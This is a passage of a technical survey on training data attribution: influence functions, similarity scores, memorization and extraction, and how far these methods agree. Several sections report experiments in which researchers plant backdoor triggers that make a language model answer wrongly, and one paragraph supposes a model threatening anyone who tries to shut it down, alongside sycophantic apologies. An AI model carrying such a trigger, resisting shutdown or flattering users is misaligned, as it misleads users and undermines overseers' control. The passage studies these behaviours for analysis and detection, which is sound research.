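Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the model answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The training set included 500 examples that taught this rule and 500 harmless ones that paired the same trigger phrases with correct answers in another context. Hidden-state similarity scored 0.492 at finding the harmful examples, far above chance, though the result varied greatly between training runs. However, the 500 examples it ranked highest also included about twice as many of the harmless trigger examples as a random selection would. Its score was identical whether the researchers asked about the wrong answer or the right one, as expected of a method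 that ignores the behavior being explained. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity scored 0.626 and beat all four gradient methods, the best of which scored 0.464. When a behavior depends on a distinctive phrase, matching that phrase can be an effective but imperfect way to find the training data responsible.

### From influence on a concept to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues arrive at a similarity score by starting with an influence function and simplifying it until only a projection on a probe is left. They measure behavior by the activation of a concept, v·a(q), instead of the loss on one particular answer, because gradients for a single answer tend to favor training texts with similar wording. They call the resulting score Concept Influence. In the steps below, a positive score means that training on example k strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.

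1. The full score is −∇(v·a(q)) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ, the influence of example k on the concept's activation.
2. Replacing the Hessian H with the identity matrix gives −∇(v·a(q)) · ∇ℓₖ. This drops the curvature. By the chain rule, the result equals −v·Mgₖ. Here gₖ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations at the probe's layer. The matrix M plays the role of K above and describes how parameter changes that move the activations on the example also move those on the query.
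3. Replacing M with the identity matrix gives −v·gₖ. The query entered only through M, so it is now gone.
4. Replacing −gₖ with a difference of activations gives v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the training answer to prompt x and y′ is the answer the model itself would write. This is the projection difference that Chen and colleagues used in the persona vectors work.
5. Dropping the model's own answer leaves the plain projection v·a(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter.

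Step 4 is the least exact. Training on y should move the model's activations from those for its own answer toward those for y, so the difference between them is a reasonable substitute for the gradient. However, the difference and the gradient may point in different directions, and Kowal and colleagues describe the relation as approximate.

The four-example model shows how much error each step introduces. Let the output be the model's only activation, and let v = 1, so that the "concept" is a high output. The training answer is then the label, and the model's own answer is f(x). With squared-error loss, −gₖ is exactly the label minus the output, so step 4 introduces no error.

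| Score for the query (1, 0) | A or A′ | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Without curvature | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Projection difference | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.3 |
| Plain projection | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity to the query | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual removal effect | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

Without the query, M gets a positive score because its label is 3 and the model outputs only 2.7, even though M is irrelevant to this query. The projection difference still has the right sign for A and B, and it would give a score of 0 to C, from which the model has nothing to learn. By contrast, the plain projection gives C a score of 1/2 and ranks M first.

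The same thing can happen with real data. Suppose a training answer is very flattering, but the model would have written something just as flattering. The plain projection is then high, and the projection difference is about zero. Kowal and colleagues themselves warn that the plain projection can single out examples that resemble what the model already writes, and that fine-tuning on those would change little.

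Both projection methods are faster than Concept Influence. In tests by Kowal and colleagues on 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to estimate and invert the Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, mostly because the model had to write its own answer to each prompt, and the plain projection took 57. Both projections also work on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it first. In retraining tests, they were competitive when the fine-tuning data resembled the situations in which the behavior appeared, but less reliable when it did not.

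### A report of resemblance or a substitute for influence

One can interpret a similarity score as showing only which training texts the model represents as similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues define training data attribution this way for Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be interpretable. They explicitly disclaim causation, since a claim of influence would require estimating what retraining would do. They consider the score meaningful if it reflects the model's own representations rather than an external measure of similarity.

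This claim is modest, and a person can partly check it by reading the retrieved texts, but it is harder to satisfy in practice than it sounds. The search index stores vectors for the about 11 billion short passages in Steerling-8B's training corpus, and a different, smaller embedding model produced those vectors. To search the index, Madsen and colleagues average Steerling's internal activations over a passage of output, then use a small additional network to translate the average into the embedding model's space. The ranking therefore depends partly on which texts the embedding model represents as similar. In their accuracy test, 96.8% of passages taken from the index appeared in the top ten results when used as queries. This shows that the compressed index works, but it doesn't test whether the translation preserves the similarities between Steerling's own activations.

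Madsen and colleagues also have trouble keeping to the disclaimer. Later in the same paper, they describe training data attribution as finding the examples that are "most influential" and call their method "a scalable proxy for influence". They suggest using it to audit whether a model generalizes from a company's fine-tuning data or falls back on what it learned in pretraining. That is a causal question, which similarity alone can't answer, because an output can closely resemble the fine-tuning data even if the model would have written the same thing without it.

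Both derivations give some support to using similarity as a substitute for influence, since they show that the two share a central component. They also show how much has to cancel out or stay constant for rankings by similarity and influence to agree. One can test whether this happens in practice by removing the most similar examples.

### Look-alikes that made no difference

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, ran such a test on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken thousands of runs, so they trained an ensemble of 22 models, each on a different half of the data, and averaged the models' predictions at every step. They assigned each image to the same number of models, in a combination that no other image shared. To remove an image, they switched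 off all the models that had trained on it and generated the sample again from the same noise. This left at least one model trained on each of the other images. For some datasets, they removed all the pictures of one celebrity or by one artist instead of a single image.

They first compared this shortcut with retraining on a dataset of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated samples, they listed the eight training images closest to it in pixel distance and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 samples with the shortcut and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. So even in this tiny dataset, the images that looked most like a sample were usually not the ones whose removal changed it most.

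When Dai and Gifford estimated the effects of removal with a linear approximation, the lists overlapped in 838 cases. The estimates agreed with visual similarity much more often than the measured effects did, so a list of influential examples may look convincing partly because of the approximation.

They then trained 23 ensembles on digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces and art. With small training sets, removing the training image closest to a generated sample was usually among the removals that changed the sample most. As the training sets grew, that removal's rank became close to random. With 8,192 handwritten digits, a generated digit often had very similar training images, but removing them one at a time did not visibly change it.

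The shortcut of switching off half the ensemble also weakens the contribution of every other image, so some of the measured change is not due to the removed image. This makes the rankings less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the finding that look-alikes often made no difference, because those samples stayed the same even with half the models switched off.

In large training sets, though, hardly any single image made much difference, whether or not it looked like the generated image. Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any one source could cause, and found that it shrank steadily as the training set grew. In one experiment on black-and-white digits, they assigned about 60,000 images to 190 random groups. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one group left every pixel unchanged.

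The study is therefore evidence against using similarity to estimate the effect of removing one example. It is weaker evidence about groups, because Dai and Gifford did not remove several look-alikes together, and redundant images may matter as a group even if removing any one of them would change little. A fairer test would remove the hundred closest look-alikes at once and compare the result with removing a hundred random images.

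## Memorization as a form of responsibility

When a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, that passage seems plainly responsible for the output. Researchers call this memorization, but they test for it in different ways. Some compare how well models perform on the passage when trained with and without it. Others prompt a single trained model and check whether it reproduces the text. A passage with many near-copies in the data can fail the first test and pass the second, because a model trained without the passage can still learn it from the copies.

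### An example's effect on itself

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization for models that sort inputs into classes. For an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[h₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where h is a model trained on the full dataset and h₋ᵢ is one trained without example i. The probabilities are over chance in training. This is the removal effect with the example itself as the query and accuracy as the behavior measure, and researchers also call it self-influence. It is near 1 if the model gets the label right only because it trained on that example, and near 0 if the rest of the data teaches the same label.

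The four-example model outputs a number instead of a class, so we use its output at the example's own input in place of accuracy.

| | M | A | A, if the data had no A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the example's own input | 2.7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Output there after removing the example | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Self-influence | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Influence function's estimate of it | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
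| Effect on the query, f(q) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The model's output on M's input depends entirely on having trained on M, yet removing M leaves f(q) at 1/2. An example can therefore be fully memorized and bear no responsibility for the behavior in question.

Because of M's high leverage, the influence function again gives only a tenth of the true value. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) measured memorization with influence functions, but these estimates can even rank examples in the wrong order. If M had input (0, 10) and label 10, its self-influence would be 9.9, about 60 times A's, but the influence function would estimate it at 0.098, below its estimate of 0.125 for A.

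Feldman wanted to explain why accurate models memorize so many labels, including wrong ones. A class such as birds contains many kinds, and some kinds appear only once in the training data. Memorizing that one example helps the model classify the next bird of its kind if the kind is merely uncommon, but doesn't help if the example is an outlier or has a wrong label. A learning algorithm can't distinguish these cases when it has only one example, so it does best by memorizing in both. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In that case, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

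Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with the models trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points, so memorized images are useful as a group.

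Few memorized images had a visible effect individually. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 training images had a memorization score above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which such an image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points, and found 1,015. So at most 6% of the memorized images had an effect that large on any test image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, however, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%.

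A larger test set would probably contain matches for more of the memorized images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features, an effect that a search for look-alike test images could miss. Still, *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise says that rare examples tend to have high self-influence, but only some of them significantly affect any test example.

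### Counterfactual memorization in language models

A language model doesn't get a whole document right or wrong, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, replaced the correct label with the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the text before them. Call this share M(S, x) for a model trained on the subset S and tested on document x. The counterfactual memorization of x is

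mem(x) = E[M(S, x) | x in S] − E[M(S, x) | x not in S],

averaged over random subsets and over chance in training.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" estimated counterfactual memorization in three collections of news, web and Wikipedia text, each cut to about 2 million documents. For each collection, 400 models were trained, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. The models were small even for 2021, with 112 million parameters, and they were trained for 60 passes over their data, which encourages memorization far more than the usual one or two.

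Odd texts had the highest scores. An old press notice entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens after training on it. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Notices about new stock options, which follow a template with only the company and the figures changed, scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't trained on a particular notice had trained on many similar ones. The most difficult documents also had low scores, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them.

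The influence of x on another document x′ is the difference in M(S, x′) between runs with and without x. One news report on a turkey recall had a memorization score of 0.21 but raised accuracy on another outlet's report of the same recall by only 0.036. The largest effects were between nearly identical texts. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 had much smaller maximum effects on held-out text, possibly because many were badly formatted and contained nothing useful for predicting other text.

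### Verbatim extraction

Studies of large models usually test a single finished model instead of training hundreds. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p. The model must always choose the most probable next token, so the output isn't random.

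They applied the test to models of the GPT-Neo family, which had up to 6 billion parameters and were then among the largest that anyone could download. The largest of them could reproduce at least 1% of its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile. In a sample chosen to include many repeated and long passages, they found that:

- a model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the passages;
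- passages that occurred more often in the data were more likely to be extractable;
- the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

The last result means that a model may have memorized a passage even if a prompt fails to extract it, since a longer prompt might work.

Extraction also doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the text. Carlini and colleagues made a rough comparison by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other web text. It completed about 6% of the passages correctly, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "Good morning" as an example of a phrase that a fixed recall threshold would wrongly flag.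 It proposes a threshold based on how well a model could recall the string after learning the language from the rest of the data.

### Near-duplicates

Repetition makes a text easier to extract but lowers its counterfactual memorization score. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and this score. In the four-example model, adding A′ likewise raises the output at A's input from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers A's self-influence from 1/3 to 1/6.

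Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both effects in one experiment. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals and four copies of each, with one token of the answer replaced in each copy. Self-influence here is how much training on a record lowers the model's loss on that record. BLEU measures how closely the model's answer matches the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

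| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence but were five times as extractable. In 15 out of 16 runs that left out a given version, at least one of the other four was present, so the model had usually learned most of the answer anyway. An audit based on self-influence alone would have rated the most exposed texts as the safest. Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training example on the text. If several examples have almost the same influence, the text probably has near-duplicates.

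Near-copies are common in training data, and standard cleaning, which deletes exact duplicates, misses many of them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a made-up 100-token passage into each of 100 books, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested whether its loss revealed which passages it had seen. They scored the test by AUC, the probability that it ranks a seen passage above an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ten exact copies gave 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. Replacing four tokens in each of the other nine copies lowered the score only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. In The Pile, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences also had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

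### Why matching text is weak evidence

A match between a model's output and a training document does not prove that the model learned the text from that document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted each with the first 25 tokens of every document. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model completed the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. To test whether these completions depended on the matching text, they deleted every occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained the model again from scratch.

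The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the data for neighbors of a few of these, chosen at random, and found near-duplicates for all of them. Under a much stricter filter, which removed any window of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, about 1% were still completed. These were mostly patterns that a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having trained on them verbatim.

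A document can also teach a model a text without matching it. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen and fine-tuned the models on scrambled versions, for example with every second token replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original word for word. A search for matching phrases would have missed all the documents responsible.

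These results undermine claims about a particular document more than claims about memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that many of the supposedly unseen texts had near-copies in the training data, so the models had memorized them in any useful sense. They propose comparing each suspect passage with similar text that the model can't have trained on. One computes the probability that the model gives each passage after its opening words, and then

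p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen passages. Suppose one claims memorization only when p is at most 0.01. If the unseen passages really are comparable, an unseen passage will then pass as memorized at most 1% of the time.

They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, using Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model correctly completed the next 10 for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token completions the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage behind the 0.04% had a source in the training data. Long matches are therefore much better evidence of memorization than short ones. But a passage that passes this test may have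 a high probability because of near-copies, so identifying the documents the model learned it from still requires removing them from the training data.

OLMoTrace, a public tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*, searches for matches in the full training data of several OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data, using an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows.
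2. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest tokens, about 23 for a reply of 450 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, the word-overlap score, against the prompt and the whole reply.

OLMoTrace does all this in about 4.5 seconds. The results help users check a claim against its possible sources, or see that a striking phrase is not new. However, the tool's developers warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the reply. For example, when a model solving a competition problem calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, OLMoTrace found the same line of arithmetic in the fine-tuning data. The model may have copied the line, or it may have learned the formula from thousands of other calculations. Asking the model for a similar calculation that appears nowhere in the data would help distinguish these explanations.

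Small edits can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up the match.

### How much models memorize

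Estimates of how much a model can memorize vary with the method, but all are small compared with a modern training set. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two earlier measurements, about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts and about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that reaching 2 bits takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures give only 1 bit. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, with capacity growing in proportion to model size.

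Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store only about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, that is about 4 bits per 1,000-token document. Most documents must therefore affect a model mainly through what they have in common with others, and memorization can't be the main way pretraining data shapes behavior.

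But memorization varies widely between books. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on four books from its training data. They compared each book with a later one by the same author, and counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage in the later book, after excluding quotations from older texts. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

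Much of this text would never appear in practice. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with unseen text and also appears within a realistic number of attempts.

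### When memorization is the right notion

Memorization is the right notion of responsibility when the harm lies in the specific text. If a model reveals a private phone number, it could not have learned the digits from general patterns in the rest of the data. The same applies to long copied passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole copyrighted novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In both cases, the measure of risk is whether someone can extract the text in a realistic number of attempts. Preventing extraction means finding all the copies and near-copies, so the relevant quantity is the effect of removing them together.

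Memorization also matters when test questions have leaked into the training data, because a high score is then poor evidence of skill. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With a single copy, models beat the estimated limit for training on clean data with unlimited computing power. The advantage was fragile and depended on the length of the solution and on how much randomness the model used in choosing tokens. Later training can also erase much of the effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that, by the end of training, including benchmark answers four times had raised scores by only about 1 percentage point, while including them 144 times had raised scores by 19 points.

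A harder case is a model that produces an alarming sentence, such as a threat against anyone who tries to shut it down. The model may have memorized the sentence from a film script, or the sentence may come from a disposition to resist being shut down. If the sentence is only memorized, its exact wording should be far more probable than paraphrases of similar length, and rewording the prompt should often make it disappear. Retraining without the script and its near-copies should also remove it. A disposition should also show up in other wordings and in what the model does when it can use tools. The two can occur together, so a match with a film script doesn't rule out the disposition.

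Stock phrases raise the same difficulty for sycophancy. A model that gives way to a user may open with an apology that appears in thousands of training documents. Memorization can explain the wording of the apology, but not why the model apologized when its answer was right, since it could have used the same words after a real mistake.

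## How much the notions disagree when measured

The differences between removal, gradients, similarity and memorization matter because the four often single out different training examples, even in the four-example model. The table collects that model's scores for the query (1, 0) from the earlier sections. A positive number means that the example raised the output, except in the last row, which shows how far each example moved the output at its own input toward its own label.

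| Notion | Score | A or A′ | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Removal effect | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Removal | Shapley value | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gradient | Influence function | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Gradient | Dot product in the final model | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient | TracIn, over 40 steps | 1.12 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Similarity | Cosine similarity to the query | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity | Plain projection | 1 | 0 | 3 |
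| Memorization | Self-influence | 0.17 | 0.17 | 2.7 |

The removal and gradient scores all rank A first, M second and B last, and differ only in size. Cosine similarity gives A and B the same score. The plain projection and self-influence rank M first, although removing M changes nothing.

The gradient scores no longer agree when the query is (1, 1), where the output is w₁ + w₂. A small gradient step on M raises this output more than a step on A does (0.9 against 0.5 per unit of step size). The influence function gives A the higher score (0.125 against 0.09) because the loss curves more steeply along w₂ than along w₁. Retraining again ranks M first.

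### Changing one part of the claim at a time

Li and colleagues define a responsibility claim by its behavior measure, its change to the example and its training process. They varied these parts one at a time, using a penalized logistic regression that classifies small pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute most of the effects exactly. They trained it on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 candidate examples by their influence on each of 1,000 queries.

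They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured what share of the top 5% in one ranking was also in the top 5% of the other, which would be about 5% by chance.

| Part changed | Comparison | τ | Overlap of top 5% |
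|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 100% |
| Behavior measure | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 93% |
| Behavior measure | Loss and raw score | 0.41 | 79% |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Change to the example | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.96 | 91% |
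| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 38% |

The raw score is the number the model gives the correct class before it turns the scores into probabilities. A training example that lifts every class's score equally increases the raw score but leaves the loss unchanged, so the two measures can rank examples very differently. The hard margin is the raw score minus the highest score of any wrong class. The soft margin instead subtracts a combined score for all the wrong classes. It always rises when the loss falls, so switching between the soft margin and the loss can't reorder the examples.

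Removing an example and adding weight to it gave similar rankings as long as the added weight was small. If the loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, each image has a weight of 0.00005. Adding 0.1 is then like adding 2,000 copies of the image, which unsurprisingly ranks examples differently from deleting the image.

The choice of training process mattered most, since a single step leaves out how the other examples counteract the change, which the inverse Hessian includes. Li and colleagues approximated full re-optimization with a damped version of the inverse-Hessian estimate and did not retrain the model for this comparison. The two rankings had a τ of only 0.04, but they shared 38% of their top examples, more than seven times the chance rate. Most images probably have so little effect on a given query that their order is nearly arbitrary. Because τ counts all of them,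 it suggests more disagreement than there is at the top of the lists.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The results for the behavior measure and the training process were similar to the earlier ones, but the rankings by removal and by extra weight were now unrelated, with a τ of −0.05 or 0.06 depending on the weight. They count this as the same pattern, but a measurement problem seems more likely. If the network had not settled at a minimum, optimizing it further would change its output whatever they did to the example. That shared drift would count as a positive effect in one score and a negative one in the other. The two scores agreed on the direction of an example's effect in only 5% to 11% of cases, whereas unrelated scores would be expected to agree in half.

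### When the measure misses the behavior

For larger models, Li and colleagues planted bad examples and checked which rankings placed them near the top. In one experiment, they mislabeled a fifth of 45,000 training photographs, then ranked them all by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 correctly labeled photographs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.2 for a random ranking.

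| Method | Loss | Raw score | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Influence function | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The influence function looks much better than TracIn when loss is the measure, but much worse when the raw score is used. A benchmark that uses only one measure may therefore favor the methods that happen to suit that measure.

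Retraining without the top tenth of TracIn's ranking raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the raw score and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Removing a random tenth of the photographs lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 2.6, so these figures are noisy. The gap between TracIn with the raw score and random removal is large enough to take seriously, but differences of about a point are not.

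The choice of measure mattered even more for the language model Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on science questions, some with wrong answers and some with mismatched explanations. Gradient methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when the measure depended only on the answer letter, but only between 0.11 and 0.13, barely above chance, when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation's loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where the gradient dot product scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with a measure of the answer. The default measure, the average loss over the whole reply, was better at finding bad explanations than bad answers, because the answer is only a small part of the reply. A study of sycophancy that used this default might therefore mostly find the training examples behind the wording of an apology.

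The planted backdoor made the model answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Li and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how often the trigger still worked. This tests whether a method that is better at detecting the backdoor examples also better predicts the effect of removing them.

| Ranking | Share of the planted examples removed | Trigger success after retraining |
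|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 81% |
| Random | 11% | 81% |
| Gradient dot product, answer's raw score | 22% | 80% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer's raw score | 84% | 5% |
| All planted examples | 100% | 5% |

The gradient dot product found twice as many of the planted examples as a random choice would, but removing them had almost no effect because the remaining 390 or so were enough to teach the backdoor. TracIn with the answer margin left about 125, which were not enough. When a behavior has redundant causes, a partly correct ranking can therefore do as badly on a removal test as a worthless one.

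### Twelve methods compared directly

Planted examples show which ranking is better at one task. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth asked instead how far the rankings agree with each other. They compared 12 methods from four families:

- gradients, in raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-corrected form;
- the model's internal states, including hidden states and attention patterns;
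- two separate text embedding models;
- word overlap, including BM25.

The study fine-tuned seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, it compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

Only the two embedding models' rankings were clearly correlated with each other. The gradient methods' rankings correlated moderately with each other at best, and negligibly with those of the embedding methods. The pattern was similar in all seven models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

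Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and took the difference between the two documents' scores under the first method. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the second method's ranking from that difference. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families of methods. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap and embeddings.

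Some gradient methods had high accuracy on this test but almost no rank correlation with the Hessian-corrected scores. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. This is hard to accept, because the order of the pairs determines the full ranking. The regression has only one input and a separate weight for each query, so it can only repeat the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must rank documents similarly for some queries and in nearly opposite orders for others. It is unclear why correcting for curvature would do that, and the approximate Hessian they used may be the cause. Either way, it would not be safe to substitute one method for the other without knowing for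 which queries the order reverses.

The two authors also read the nearest neighbors of selected documents under four of the methods. In mathematics and code, neighbors tended to share a structure, such as a problem broken into steps. In reading comprehension and factual questions, they tended to share a type of question or answer. BM25 often matched documents by the stock phrases in their prompts. Under raw gradients, hidden states and an embedding model, refusals of unsafe requests were often close to replies about the model's knowledge cutoff, although their topics are unrelated. The top results for a refusal traced with these methods are therefore likely to include some of those replies.

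Schoenegger and Roth did not remove any documents and retrain, so their study can't show which family is closer to the removal effect.

### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Facts allow a more direct test, because people can judge whether a passage states one. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced this test, which they called fact tracing, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on sentences from Wikipedia and selected facts it learned only during that stage. They checked whether attribution methods ranked the sentences stating each fact above a few hundred others. Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. It is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked correct sentence is always in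 second place.

BM25 scored 0.78, hidden-state similarity 0.64 and TracIn 0.49 (0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining). The order reversed on invented facts about entities with several spellings, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", where TracIn scored 1.00, hidden-state similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.88. The invented facts removed two advantages that BM25 had on real ones. Real names looked the same wherever they appeared, and the model had probably seen the real facts in pretraining, so their sentences produced only small gradients for TracIn to use.

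Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied the test to a full pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and scored every passage for 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. Their method, TrackStar, compares projected gradients of unit length after correcting for curvature. It also gives less weight to gradient directions that all the queries share, since these mostly reflect the question template.

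The rankings were scored in two ways. The first was the reciprocal rank of the highest-ranked passage that an automatic classifier labeled as stating the fact. The second was how much the probability of the correct answer rose after the finished model was trained for one more step on a single passage, averaged over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability |
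|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Text embedding | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

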